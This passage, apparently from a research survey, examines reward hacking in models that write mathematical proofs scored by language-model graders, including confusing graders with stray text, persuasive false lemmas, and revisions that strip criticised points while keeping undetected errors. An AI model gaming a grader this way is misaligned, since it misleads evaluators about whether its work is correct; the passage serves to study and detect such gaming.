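There is much less direct evidence about models that write proofs in ordinary language. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign of gaming. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems, though Gemini's grades were occasionally a little more generous. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation that contained an algebraic error and too many gaps, written for Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO. Other models often try similar calculations on this problem, so Qu and colleagues do not regard it as deliberate gaming.

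This is encouraging, but the evaluator compared the proofs with Gemini's marks, whereas the model had trained against GPT-OSS-20B. If the model learned to exploit the smaller grader's weaknesses, this would be easier to see in proofs that GPT-OSS-20B marked high and a human marked low.

Li and colleagues warn that a grader of whole proofs is more vulnerable than a check of final answers. Before grading, they replace responses that contain stray formatting markers or severe repetition with a harmless fallback answer. This stops the model from earning rewards by confusing the grader with such text, but it doesn't filter out a well-formatted proof with a persuasive false lemma.

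A model can also come to satisfy a grader without training, by revising a proof in response to the grader's feedback. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes deeply flawed proofs that a grader accepted almost every time after such revisions. The paper suggests that each revision removes what the grader criticized and leaves the errors it cannot detect. Its method therefore gives the model only a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions.

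Revising solutions to satisfy a strict proof grader can make the answers worse. When Qu and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2's search procedure with QED-Nano on IMO-AnswerBench, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected solutions that skipped details and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. With GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

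Checking the results with a different grader reveals some of these problems, but different models can share a weakness. At the 2026 IMO, Nemotron's own graders and the independent jury of models both gave it roughly 32 points in total, while the official markers gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of model graders gave too much credit to proofs that received one point each from the official markers.
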